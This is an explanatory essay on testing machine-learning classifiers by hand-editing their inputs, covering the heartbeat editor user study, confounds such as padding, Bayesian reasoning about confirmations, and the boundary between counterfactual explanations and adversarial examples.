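In the route test, the lengths must match mathematically, so a mismatch proves that the program has an error. A classifier test is less conclusive because it relies on an expert's judgement, which may be wrong. For example, a physician may expect a stretched beat to look normal, but stretching it too far could make it look ventricular, because a broad QRS complex is a sign of that class. An unexpected shift could therefore mean that the model is wrong, that the expectation is wrong, or both.

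Passing a test proves less than failing one. Chen and colleagues make this point about program checkers, a related technique, where a rejected output is definitely wrong but an accepted one may be wrong too. Likewise, a classifier that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs would pass any invariance test that leaves the drain unchanged.

### When an edit changes several things

Few edits change only one feature. Freiesleben describes a rejected loan applicant who sees a version of her application that the model would have accepted. This version changes the feature that matters, but it also changes her gender from female to male. Gender has no effect on this model's prediction, yet she would reasonably conclude that she was rejected partly because of it.

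Stretching a heartbeat may have a similar problem that is harder to see. This type of network needs fixed-length inputs, but heartbeats vary in length. In *ECG Heartbeat Classification* (Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh, 2018), the software cuts the recording into 10-second windows and finds the median time T between beats in each window. It then takes a section of length 1.2T for each beat and fills the rest of the input with zeros. Suresh and colleagues copied that paper's network for the heartbeat editor. The beats they used have the same sampling rate and kind of padding, so they were probably prepared the same way.

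If so, the amount of padding indicates how fast the patient's heart was beating. With a total length of 1.5 seconds, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Time between beats | Recorded section | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.00 s | 1.20 s | 0.30 s |
| 75 | 0.80 s | 0.96 s | 0.54 s |
| 100 | 0.60 s | 0.72 s | 0.78 s |

Suppose a physician stretches the whole trace from the last row by 20% and the editor keeps the total length fixed. The recorded section grows to 0.864 seconds and the padding shrinks to 0.636 seconds, the lengths that a heart beating about 83 times a minute would produce. The edit widens the beat but also makes the patient's heart rate look slower, so a shift towards normal could come from either change. The recorded section is also longer than the usual gap between beats, so it often includes part of a neighbouring beat, which the stretching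 moves too.

This is an inference from how Kachuee and colleagues prepared their data. Neither they nor Suresh and colleagues report testing whether padding affects the predictions. *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps* (Jones, Deligianni and Dalton, 2022) provides some indirect support. Its researchers trained a different network on the same heartbeat collection and also filled short beats with zeros. For normal beats and atrial premature beats (a kind of supraventricular beat), the saliency maps highlighted the QRS complex in one recording channel and the very end of the other. The researchers suggested that the network was possibly using the end to determine the beat's length.

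That network found 97% of atrial premature beats in test data from patients it had trained on, but 32% in data from new patients. Jones and colleagues think its neglect of medically important parts of the trace could explain the drop. Their evidence on padding is only suggestive, because a saliency map does not show what the network does with a region. Their software also cut and padded the beats differently.

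Comparing how often each class has padding is not enough to rule the problem out. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Weight-Pruned, Log-Quantised Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports such a check on 8,528 heart recordings. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, made up 8.62% of the padded recordings and 8.89% of all recordings. These percentages could hardly have differed much, because 90% of the recordings had padding. The same counts show that 97% of the noisy recordings had padding, compared with 86% of those with other abnormal rhythms. The comparison also ignores the amount of padding in each recording, which is what could reveal heart rate.

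### When the edited input is unlike the training data

An edit can change only the intended feature and still produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The measured effect is real, but it may not show how the model handles ordinary inputs.

Freiesleben explains why images are especially prone to this. The training images cover only a tiny fraction of the possible pixel combinations. A classifier does well on images close to the training data, but elsewhere it has to extrapolate. It must still assign every input to one of a few classes, even when none of them makes sense. A small change can therefore produce an image unlike the training data, for which the classifier's prediction means little.

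The heartbeat data offer a simpler example. The software of Kachuee and colleagues rescales each 10-second window to run from zero to one, and accepts a point as the main spike of a beat only if it is higher than 0.9. If the editor's beats went through this process, amplifying a beat with a peak of 0.95 by 20% gives a peak of 1.14, higher than any value in the training data. Dampening it by 20% gives 0.76, too low for the software to have accepted it as a beat. A physician would consider both edits modest changes in height, but the network may never have received a beat like either of them. This is also an inference, and it would not hold if the editor rescaled the beat after each edit.

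If the closest training beat is much further from the edited beat than training beats usually are from each other, the output is less trustworthy. A short distance is less informative, because a network can give similar embeddings to a strange input and an ordinary one.

### When the effect depends on the rest of the input

An edit to one beat shows the effect on that beat. The effect on another beat may be smaller, absent or in the opposite direction, because networks combine features. In the following invented example, a model looks for beats that are both narrow and lacking a P wave. A physician starts with a normal beat and makes two edits, separately and then together:

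| Version of the beat | Supraventricular score | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | |
| Compressed | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| P wave flattened | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Both edits | 0.80 | +0.70 |

The separate edits suggest that neither feature matters much. If their effects simply added up, the two edits together would raise the score by 0.15, but they raise it by 0.70. The remaining 0.55 is the interaction between them. For two edits A and B, the formula is

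I = f(both) − f(A) − f(B) + f(x)

An interaction can also hide a feature that the model does use. Suppose that either a missing P wave or a narrow QRS complex is enough for a supraventricular prediction. If a beat has both signs, stretching its QRS complex won't change the prediction, because the missing P wave still supports it. The physician might conclude that the model ignores width, although width would decide the prediction for a beat with a P wave. An unchanged prediction for one input therefore doesn't show that the model never uses the feature.

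How far an edit moves the score also depends on the starting score. A network typically computes a score by converting a number that can take any value into one between 0 and 1, which compresses differences near the ends. With two classes, the original number is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a score of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises a score of 0.99 only to 0.9986. A tester comparing scores would see a large effect on the first input and almost none on the second, even though the log-odds changed equally. Comparing changes in log-odds avoids this problem, but it does not help with the neighbour display, where the shares are counts of training examples.

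### When another hypothesis predicts the same shift

A correct prediction about an edit supports a hypothesis only to the extent that competing hypotheses predicted something else. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of evidence, makes this precise. Let H be the hypothesis that the model responds to the width of the beat, R a rival hypothesis, and E the observed shift. If exactly one of the two hypotheses is true, then

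P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | R) P(R)]

P(H) is the probability of H before the edit (the prior), P(H | E) is its probability after the shift (the posterior), and P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the shift if H is true.

Suppose that a physician gives both hypotheses a prior of 0.5, and that the shift has a 0.9 chance of appearing if H is true. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the rival. If the rival gives the shift a chance of 0.7, the posterior is

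(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56

The expected result appeared, but the physician should be barely more confident than before. If the probability of the shift under the rival hypothesis is only 0.1, the same result raises the probability of H to 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

| Chance of the shift under the rival | Probability of H if the shift appears | Probability of H if it does not |
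|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In the first row, a failed prediction would have been more informative than a successful one, since it would have lowered the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.25. Repeating the test on other beats helps less than it may seem. Even if the results were independent, it would take nine successful tests in a row to raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. They probably aren't independent, because whatever caused a misleading shift in one beat is likely to cause one in the next.

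Shifts towards normal in the heartbeat editor probably resemble the first row. Normal beats make up 89.3% of the data, so they probably fill much of the embedding space. One rival hypothesis is that many sizeable edits push an abnormal beat towards normal, whatever feature they change. If an edit moved a beat to the position of a random training example, that example would be normal about nine times in ten. Real edits don't move beats at random, so the chance of a shift under this hypothesis is not simply 89.3%, but it could easily be high enough to make the expected result weak evidence.

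The same kind of shift can seem to confirm a correct medical expectation or a mistaken one, and Suresh and colleagues describe an example of each. In their demonstration with the narrow supraventricular beat, they took the shift towards normal as confirmation that the model was responding to narrowness. In their user study, a participant stretched a beat that the model had classified as ventricular, saw the same shift and became more confident that narrowness had led to the ventricular prediction. But ventricular beats are typically broad, as another participant pointed out. Suresh and colleagues link some unexpected shifts towards normal to the shortage of training examples in the other classes.

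A shift away from normal would be a better test. If the model treats narrowness as a sign of a supraventricular beat, compressing a suitable normal beat should move the prediction towards that class. The rival hypothesis does not predict this shift, because that class makes up only 2.7% of the data. Such a shift would therefore be closer to the second row, although changes in padding could still explain it.

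### Designing a more informative edit

A control edit changes something that should not matter, by the same amount as the main edit. For a heartbeat, the control might stretch a flat part of the trace by as many milliseconds as the main edit stretches the QRS complex. Both edits make the recorded section longer and leave less padding. If T_A is the main edit and T_C the control, the difference between their effects is

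[f(T_A(x)) − f(x)] − [f(T_C(x)) − f(x)] = f(T_A(x)) − f(T_C(x))

The original score cancels out, so the physician can simply compare the two edited beats. The physician can also lengthen the QRS complex and shorten a flat part by the same amount, which keeps the padding constant. The heartbeat editor already allows this. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Edit | Supraventricular score | Change |
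|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | |
| QRS complex 40 milliseconds longer | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Flat part 40 milliseconds longer | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| QRS complex longer, flat part shorter by the same amount | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The first edit alone would suggest that the model relies heavily on the width of the QRS complex. The other two suggest that most of the shift came from the longer trace or the reduced padding. The timing between beats can matter medically, so the control is not perfectly neutral, and an expert has to choose it as carefully as the main edit.

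To see how the score changes with the size of the edit, a physician could stretch the QRS complex by 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% and record the score each time. A steady change fits the hypothesis that the model responds to width. A large shift after a 5% stretch suggests that the prediction was fragile, and a sudden change at 40% may mean that the edited beat no longer resembles the training data. A sudden change can also be legitimate, since some medical criteria have thresholds. Varying the size of the stretch does not separate the effect of width from that of padding, because both change with every step.

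Reversing an edit can test either the editing process or the hypothesis. Stretching a beat and then compressing it by the same amount should restore the original trace and score. If it does not, the editing process has altered the beat in some other way, perhaps by smoothing the line or cutting off its end. Applying the opposite edit to a beat from the other class tests the hypothesis. If widening narrow beats removes the supraventricular prediction, narrowness was necessary for it in those beats. If narrowing normal beats produces that prediction, narrowness was also sufficient in those. A feature can be necessary without being sufficient, as in the invented model that requires both a narrow beat and a missing P wave.

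Writing the expectation down beforehand helps only if it is specific. "Stretching should affect the prediction" is too vague, because a shift in either direction would satisfy it. A useful expectation includes the class, the direction of the shift, the smallest shift that would count, the result that would contradict the hypothesis, and the result predicted by the main rival hypothesis. If both hypotheses predict the same result, the physician can choose a different edit before running the model. Chen and colleagues choose their tests similarly, by assuming that the program contains a particular fault and looking for an input that would expose it.

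### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

These precautions concern edits that a person chooses. When an algorithm searches for the edit, the result may not explain anything. Researchers call a small change that alters a prediction a counterfactual explanation when it helps someone understand the model, and an adversarial example when it causes the model to make a mistake. In a typical adversarial example, a network confidently assigns a photograph to the wrong class because of changes too faint for a person to notice.

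Both kinds of search can solve the same problem. Given an input x, a desired output y′ and a model f, the algorithm chooses a new input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y′)

The distance d measures how much the input changed, d′ measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and λ sets the balance between them. The formula does not require the change to make sense to a person.

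Freiesleben illustrates the two outcomes with handwritten digits. In one pair of images, changing the line at the lower left turns a six into a five for both the model and a human reader, so the change looks like an explanation. In another, the change looks like an attack, because scattered dots around a zero make the model classify it as a five although a person would still read it as a zero.

Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, acknowledged that an adversarial example is a counterfactual under another name. They suggested that the two differ in practice because adversarial methods use unsuitable measures of distance and produce images that could not occur in the real world. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. Other researchers had fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel,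 so a change can be small, visible and confined to one place without explaining anything. Adversarial images can also fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them, so they can occur in the real world.

Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same and differ in what the changed features mean to people. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because people understand income, while a list of altered pixel values is not. But understanding the feature is not enough to distinguish the two. In Freiesleben's example, a loan applicant gains approval by falsely claiming to have two more pets. The number of pets is easy to understand, yet the change exploits a flaw in the model.

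Freiesleben instead argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. His main argument that the two concepts differ uses an imaginary classifier that is always right. An algorithm could still find the smallest change to an image of a three that makes this classifier predict a nine, so counterfactuals exist. But the changed image really would be a nine, so no adversarial examples exist. He adds, as a less important difference, that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different prediction, while an adversarial example only needs to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. In his doctoral thesis, he describes adversarial examples as counterfactuals that change the prediction without changing the correct answer.

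The argument about the perfect classifier is convincing as a point about definitions, but it does not refute much of Browne and Swift's case. They are right that the search procedure does not determine whether it will find a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derived limits on how much their results can differ.

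In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) applied Freiesleben's criterion to a bank where human experts can overrule the model. Advice to a rejected applicant is useful there only if following it would change the experts' decision too. In their experiments, the choice of model and distance measure often mattered more than whether the algorithm came from research on explanations or on attacks. More accurate and robust models gave less adversarial results, so whether a small edit looks like an explanation depends partly on the quality of the classifier.

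Work on images has made the boundary even less clear. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) describes a method that uses adversarial attacks to generate meaningful changes. It builds on evidence that attacks on robust classifiers, which resist small disturbances, tend to alter recognisable features. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) instead draws the boundary according to the result, requiring a counterfactual to be realistic, resemble the training data and contain changes that people can see and interpret. This is close to the position Browne and Swift rejected. These requirements are sensible for an explanation, but a realistic and visible change can still lead to a wrong prediction.

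Freiesleben's criterion is probably the most useful for a person editing inputs by hand, because it asks what the edit did to the correct answer. If the classifier was right about the original input, there are four possibilities:

| | The correct answer changes | The correct answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The prediction changes** | Expected if it changes to the right class | An error, and an adversarial example if the edit is small |
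| **The prediction stays the same** | An error, because the model missed the change | Expected |

The onion without its rings is hard to place in this table because people may disagree about whether it is still an onion. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label, and that labels can be expensive or impossible to obtain. He suggests that a causal account might help, in which an adversarial example changes a prediction through features that have no causal bearing on the correct answer. Applying this account would require knowing which features are causally relevant. An expert may know that for heartbeats, but a causal description of individual pixels may not make sense.

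An adversarial shift can still reveal something about a model's ordinary reasoning, depending on why adversarial examples exist. Freiesleben describes several competing theories. One is that these examples lie in regions that real data rarely reach, so the shift may reveal little about how the model treats normal inputs. Another is that they exploit patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people don't use. The model may then rely on the same patterns for every ordinary prediction, including the correct ones.

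## What happened when experts used these editors

The user study of the heartbeat editor is the most detailed record of experts editing a classifier's inputs. Suresh and colleagues watched 14 people with medical training classify heartbeats with and without the editor. Most participants used it to test ideas about the model, and some said the results changed how much they trusted the model. But on the study's only numerical measure, participants accepted wrong predictions about as often with the editor as without it. One physician also seems to have gained confidence from a mistaken idea about heartbeats.

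### How the heartbeat study worked

Suresh and colleagues recruited 11 physicians and 3 fourth-year medical students through their personal and professional networks. They asked participants to imagine that their workplace had adopted a tool for classifying heartbeats, and told them its model performed well overall. Each participant then used the tool over a video call, sharing the screen and explaining each decision aloud, a format known as a think-aloud study. Sessions averaged 52 minutes.

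Every participant used three displays:

- The baseline display named the predicted class and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the beat that LIME rated as most important. LIME is a common explanation method that alters an input many times and estimates how much each part affects the score. Its highlights serve as a saliency map.
- The neighbour display showed the 50 most similar training beats and their classes.
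- The editor display added the four editing tools to the neighbour display.

Participants saw the baseline and neighbour displays first, in random order, and then the editor display. Suresh and colleagues introduced each display as belonging to a different model so that participants would not carry their impressions from one to the next.

Each display came with 12 beats, three from each class, and the model's prediction was wrong for four of them. The errors followed the model's real weaknesses, with more on supraventricular beats and none on normal ones, so agreeing with a wrong prediction always meant misclassifying an abnormal beat. A third of the predictions in the study were wrong, compared with only 1.7% on the model's test set, so participants who believed the model performed well had reason to trust it too much with all three displays.

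### Agreement with right and wrong predictions

Suresh and colleagues recorded how often participants agreed with the prediction, rather than disagreed or were unsure. The table gives the average agreement rates, with the standard deviation across participants in brackets. The last column is the agreement rate for correct predictions minus the rate for wrong ones. It would be 1 for someone who agreed with every correct prediction and no wrong ones.

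| Display | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (LIME) | 0.64 (0.20) | 0.73 (0.23) | −0.09 |
| Neighbours | 0.70 (0.16) | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.22 |
| Neighbours and editor | 0.67 (0.12) | 0.50 (0.24) | 0.17 |

With the baseline display, participants agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than with correct ones. The neighbour display lowered agreement with wrong predictions from 0.73 to 0.48, and adding the editor did not lower it further (0.50). If all 14 participants judged all four beats, each rate covers 56 judgements, and participants accepted about 41 wrong predictions with the baseline display, 27 with the neighbours and 28 when the editor was added.

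The paper reports no significance test, but the standard deviations allow a rough one. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations for two displays and n is the number of participants, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

SE = √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

For the baseline and neighbour displays, this gives √(0.23²/14 + 0.27²/14) ≈ 0.095. The difference of 0.25 therefore has a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.44, so it is probably not just chance variation between participants. The difference between the neighbour and editor displays is 0.02, with an interval of about −0.17 to 0.21. The editor could have helped or harmed a fair amount without the study detecting it. (This calculation treats the displays as if different people had used them. A better one would use each participant's change from one display to the next, which the paper does not give.)

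The small number of beats is a bigger problem than the number of participants. Each rate for wrong predictions depends on only four beats, so a single beat that misled every participant would add 0.25 to it, as much as the difference between the baseline and the neighbours. Also, the baseline showed the network's own prediction, while the neighbour display showed the majority class, so the errors may not have been equally easy to spot.

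The comparison between the neighbours and the editor has other weaknesses. Participants had already judged 24 beats before they reached the editor, so they had more practice but may also have been tired. They also tended not to use the editor when the neighbours looked alike and belonged to the same class, because they saw no need to check. The rate of 0.50 therefore averages over both the beats they edited and the beats they left alone. Comparing these two groups would give better evidence about the editor, although participants chose which beats to edit and probably chose the harder ones.

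Lower agreement also does not mean better diagnosis. When the prediction was wrong, participants using the neighbours often wanted more information about the signal or the patient before deciding, rather than rejecting the prediction outright. This is sensible in a clinic, but the study counts it the same as disagreement and does not report how often participants reached the right answer.

### Why the neighbours helped

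The recordings suggest why participants accepted so many wrong predictions with the baseline display. Seven of the 14 first leaned towards the correct class, then saw the model's wrong answer and found reasons for it. Participant P7, for example, started to call a beat abnormal, then saw that the model had classified it as normal. She pointed out its small QRS complex (the tall spike) and the normal slope of its T wave, and called it normal too.

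The LIME highlights did little to prevent this, because participants often could not tell what the highlights meant. P1 asked about one highlighted section, "is it looking at the height of this, is it looking at width?" Kirchler and colleagues found the same weakness in saliency maps with faces, and here a prospective user noticed it without prompting. Even when a highlight fell where a participant would have looked, it didn't help them decide whether the prediction was right.

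With the neighbours on screen, participants could compare the beat with real examples. P14 correctly judged one beat supraventricular although most of its neighbours were normal, because the normal neighbours had a P wave (the small bump before the spike) and the beat did not. Eight participants similarly used the neighbours to work out why the model was uncertain and what to do about it. All 14 gave the prediction less weight when the overlaid traces varied a lot.

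The neighbours sometimes confused participants too. P2 thought several neighbours labelled ventricular were normal and didn't know how to interpret them. P6 asked why the annotators had labelled some odd-looking beats normal. Both reactions were reasonable, since the annotators could see the surrounding beats but the network and the participants could not.

### How participants used the editor

Suresh and colleagues list which participants did what. The following counts group those participants by training, with P1 to P3 as the students. One person can appear in more than one row.

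| Use of the editor | Physicians (of 11) | Students (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Tested a hypothesis about the model | 10 | 0 |
| Made several small edits to check stability | 4 | 2 |
| Saw a shift they could not explain or use | 4 | 1 |

Ten of the 11 physicians tested a specific hypothesis, and none of the students did. The students often said they didn't know enough to think of one, but that someone more experienced might. This is to be expected, because forming a hypothesis about an edit requires knowledge of the subject. So the editor is least useful to the people who are least able to recognise a wrong prediction themselves.

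Checking for stability requires less knowledge. P1, a student, made several small edits to a normal beat and felt reassured when the prediction mostly stayed normal. P3, another student, saw a supraventricular prediction switch quickly to normal and began to doubt that the model could tell the two classes apart. P3's doubt was well founded, because the network misclassifies about three in ten supraventricular beats. Normal beats are so common in the training data that a slightly edited one will probably still be among other normal beats, whether or not the network has learned sensible features, so P1's result is weaker evidence.

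Most of the shifts that participants could not explain occurred when an edit should have moved the beat towards an abnormal class, but the neighbours became more normal instead. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of abnormal training examples. They consider the participants' response appropriate, since they relied less on the model where it was less accurate. Participants did not think of the shortage during the session, but they understood it once the researchers explained it afterwards. A short introduction to the training data, with the share of each class, might have helped them interpret these shifts and learn from them.

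Some participants also drew general conclusions about the model from their edits. P8 said, "I can tell that the narrowness of a beat affects the decision a lot". That may be true, but stretching a whole beat changes more than its width, and P8 had edited at most 12 beats.

Other participants had trouble choosing an edit because there were so many possible ones. Suresh and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could first search for the edits that change the output most, and the physician could then pick the ones that make medical sense. This would help someone with no hypothesis, but it would also weaken the test, because the physician would be judging a result they had already seen instead of predicting one.

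### A confirmed prediction from a doubtful expectation

Participant P9, a physician, looked at a beat whose neighbours were mostly ventricular. P9 was not confident in that classification because the beat looked almost normal, but suggested a reason for it: "It's a little narrow, which is partly what ventricular means". If that was the model's reason, stretching the beat should make the prediction normal. P9 stretched it, and the neighbours became more normal. P9 then felt more confident in the model's reasoning and in classifying the original beat as ventricular.

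Suresh and colleagues present this as an example of the editor working as intended, but the medical premise, that a narrow spike suggests a ventricular beat, appears to be backwards. Another physician, P13, said of a different beat that "with ventricular ectopic, the QRS spike should be broad". This is consistent with standard cardiology. In a normal beat, the signal spreads through the ventricles along fast-conducting fibres, which makes the spike narrow. A ventricular ectopic beat starts outside the normal route and spreads more slowly through the muscle, so its spike is usually broad, although beats that start close to the fast fibres can be an exception.

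The conflict matters because the two physicians' premises lead to opposite readings of the same result:

| Belief about ventricular beats | Expected effect of stretching | Meaning of a shift towards normal |
|---|---|---|
| They are narrow (P9) | The prediction moves towards normal | The model's reasoning looks sound |
| They are broad (P13) | The prediction stays ventricular or becomes more so | The model's reasoning needs explaining |

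P13 did not run this test, so the second row is an inference from the remark about broad beats. A physician with that view should have become more suspicious of the model after seeing what P9 saw.

This account is one interpretation of the published quotations, and others are more charitable to P9. P9 may have misspoken, or confused ventricular beats with supraventricular ones, for which narrowness is a recognised sign. P9 may also have misjudged the width, because the display lacked the grid that physicians often use to measure a trace. The paper does not report the beat's true class, so P9's final answer may have been correct.

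P9 could also have been right that the network treated narrow spikes as a sign of a ventricular beat, at least for beats like this one, even though this is medically wrong. In that case the edit exposed a fault, and P9 mistook it for good reasoning because P9 held the same belief. P13's remark is some evidence against this, because all the similar examples P13 saw for a ventricular beat had broad spikes. A simpler explanation for the shift is that many edits push beats towards normal, in which case it would have been weak evidence even for a correct expectation.

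P9 later said, "If I can predict what's going to happen I'm more likely to be confident". But a match between an expectation and an output shows only that the two agree. P9 could have checked the expectation before running the edit, by asking a colleague or looking at the ventricular neighbours already on the screen. If those neighbours were broad, P9 would have had reason to doubt that narrowness had produced the prediction before making the edit.

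### What a think-aloud study can establish

A think-aloud study is good at showing that something can happen, because one clear case is enough. The recordings leave little doubt that physicians can use such an editor after only a brief demonstration, that they describe their tests in medical terms, and that unexpected shifts can leave them stuck. The method is also good at finding problems the designers did not anticipate, because participants say what confuses them as it happens.

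The study provides much weaker evidence about how often these things happen and what causes them. The ten physicians who tested hypotheses came from a group in which some people knew the researchers. Participants used the tool while the researchers watched, and had to explain how each prediction was affecting their decision. A physician alone on a busy ward might never open the editor. Having to give a reason for every decision could also change the decisions, either by making people more careful or by encouraging them to invent justifications like those that seven participants gave for wrong predictions.

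People's explanations may also differ from what influenced them. P9 said that the successful prediction raised their confidence, and it probably did, but the researchers did not measure P9's confidence before and after the edit. The researchers, who had also designed the tool, chose and grouped the quotations from the recordings. This is normal in this kind of research, but it means readers see the episodes that the tool's designers found most telling.

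Suresh and colleagues accept that their task was simpler than clinical work, where a physician would normally see a strip of beats recorded from several electrodes. They argue that this affected all three displays equally, which is a fair defense of the comparison between them. But the editor might not be as useful in a clinic, where a physician who doubts a prediction can look at the next beat instead of stretching the current one.

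### Two experts on recombined hearts

Guo and colleagues asked two experts about MiMICRI, their editor for replacing part of one heart scan with the same part of another. Only one is a physician, although the paper's summary calls both medical experts. E1 is a paediatric cardiologist with nine years' experience who uses AI daily to outline structures in heart scans. E2 is a data scientist who spent eight years on brain imaging before moving to hearts. The researchers presented the tool in three online meetings of about an hour each, and the experts separately reviewed a set of recombined scans. The evaluation is therefore better evidence of what the two thought of the method than of how they would use it on their own.

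Both experts found MiMICRI easier to interpret than existing methods. E2 had used saliency maps and said that they required some knowledge of how the network was built, whereas MiMICRI hid those details. E1 quickly formed the kind of hypothesis the tool should encourage. He said that if the classifier was predicting high blood pressure from fat in the abdomen or chest wall, replacing parts of the heart would hardly affect its prediction.

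The experiment's results leave room for this idea:

| Part replaced | Share of predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Wall of the left ventricle | 0% |
| Cavity of the left ventricle | 15.7% |
| Cavity of the right ventricle | 14.9% |
| Both cavities | 14.2% |
| Wall and cavity of the left ventricle | 19.3% |
| Wall of the left ventricle and cavity of the right | 23.0% |
| All three parts | 23.6% |

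Even with all three parts replaced, more than three quarters of the predictions stayed the same. The classifier may rely on something outside those parts, such as fat, or the replacements may have changed its scores without changing the predicted class.

E1 mainly doubted that the recombined hearts could exist. He said, "you can manipulate the image but that's not what a real person looks like". He objected for the same reason to replacing the wall of the left ventricle without its cavity, an edit that one of the paper's captions calls geometrically impossible.

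Guo and colleagues attribute the zero in the first row of the table to the mismatch between wall and cavity, but another row complicates that explanation. Replacing the wall together with the right cavity creates the same mismatch in the left ventricle, yet it changed 23.0% of predictions, compared with 14.9% for the right cavity alone. The new wall, or some flaw in how the software inserted it, evidently affected the classifier in that combination. Replacing the wall may always move the score a little, but change the predicted class only when another replacement has already brought the score close to the threshold. The published counts include only changes in class, so they are not enough to test this.

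E1 also caught errors that an automatic check was poorly suited to find. Before the meetings, Guo and colleagues checked a random set of recombined scans with a program that outlines the parts of the heart, and it found the parts where they should be. But E1 noticed a right ventricle with a double wall in one of the scans he reviewed. He said this might not affect the outlining program but would probably affect a classifier that uses the whole image. In another scan, the structures were in the wrong order. He said he was worried about how the software combined images, not about the underlying idea.

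The experts disagreed about the filters that match patients by age and other characteristics. E2 thought the filters might be unnecessary if the classifier had not received those characteristics as inputs. E1 considered them essential, because otherwise the classifier might be predicting from clinical differences between the patients. E1 has the stronger argument, because a scan can contain information about age or weight even if nobody enters either as a number.

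Guo and colleagues suggest that domain experts may be more cautious about explanations than the data scientists in an earlier study, who were quick to rationalise what they saw. E1 was cautious, but half of the medically trained participants in the heartbeat study found reasons to accept wrong predictions. E1's caution may have had more to do with his task than with his expertise, because the researchers had asked him to review the edited scans themselves. The participants in the heartbeat study were trying to classify a beat and had no particular reason to question the edit.

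### Developers and students with the What-If Tool

The What-If Tool provides some of the best evidence that editing can reveal a real fault, though its recorded users were not domain experts in the sense used so far. In the first of three cases that Wexler and colleagues describe, a machine-learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 examples into the tool to study a model already in use. After changing feature values by hand, the researcher turned to the plots that show how the prediction varies with one feature. For a feature that should have mattered a great deal, the plot was flat for every example. The researcher looked through the code and found a bug, unnoticed for some time, that kept the feature from reaching the model.

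The researcher's expectation failed, and the failure led to an explanation that somebody could check independently in the code. In P9's case, there was nothing further to look for because the expectation held.

In another case, a software engineer compared two models that predicted a health measurement. The older model's predictions were almost always higher than the newer one's, and the engineer traced this to code that had swapped the first and last measurements. The error rates had looked reasonable because the same faulty code had prepared the test data. But the engineer found the fault by comparing the models and plotting their training data, so this case is stronger evidence for the tool than for editing.

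In the remaining case, a group of MIT students studied stops by the Boston police. They trained a simple model on records of these encounters to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person they had stopped. They then edited details of encounters where the model's score was close to 0.5. They also used the tool to find the most similar encounter with the opposite prediction. In many cases, changing only the officer's identity number was enough to reverse the prediction, an effect the students had not planned to examine. Age, race and gender also affected the predictions, as they had expected, but less than the officer's identity did.

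That result describes the students' model, and it is less clear what it implies about the police. Officers work in different places and at different times, so an officer's identity number may partly stand for circumstances that the other inputs captured poorly. Still, a group that edited only the features it already suspected could easily have missed the officer feature, which is a good reason to combine manual edits with an automated search.

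In an early version of Wexler and colleagues' tool, moving the threshold for a positive prediction immediately rearranged all the points on the screen. Users found the constant movement confusing and preferred a more stable display of error counts. All three cases are successes that the tool's makers selected, so they don't show how often people spend an hour editing and find nothing, or find something that isn't there.

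### Tools with no observed users

For several other editors, the published record consists of demonstrations by the people who built them. Tenney and colleagues describe three of their own uses of the Language Interpretability Tool. In one, they examined a model that works out which person a pronoun refers to. In sentences about jobs held mostly by men, where the pronoun did refer to the worker, the model was right for 83% of male pronouns but only 37.5% of female ones. The tool made this plausible sign of bias easy to see. But its users were experts in language models who had designed it, so the example is little evidence of how well anyone else could use it.

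Cabrera and colleagues likewise report only their own examples of using the editor that removes objects from photographs. In one, removing a person from a picture of a water bottle changed the classifier's prediction to "concert". They planned to let visitors to a 2018 conference try the editor, but the paper contains no observations of users.

*Interaction as Explanation* proposes that patients and physicians could mask a suspected tumour and watch the diagnosis change, but nobody tries this in the paper, which states that it includes no user study. Its author masked parts of five images himself. When he hid the handle of a coffee mug, the prediction changed to "pill bottle", with a score of 0.44, and he concluded that the handle strongly influences the model. A patient or physician might conclude the same, or might wonder whether the prediction changed only because the mask made the picture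 look strange.

### Expert evidence from 2025 and 2026

In more recent studies, clinicians have commented on edited inputs, but mostly on edits they did not make themselves. In *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), an algorithm altered heart traces until a classifier changed its answer, and experts commented on the altered traces. When an edit changed the answer from normal to heart attack, they were concerned that the changes to the chest recordings did not fit the known location of the damage. But they also said some unexpected changes drew attention to subtle features they might have overlooked.

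Both reactions are reasonable, which is a problem for the method. An expert who sees an unexpected change can conclude either that the model is wrong or that it is using something informative. If experts have only their impressions to go on, almost any result can count in the model's favour. Settling the question would require evidence from outside the edit, such as whether patients with the subtle feature have the disease more often.

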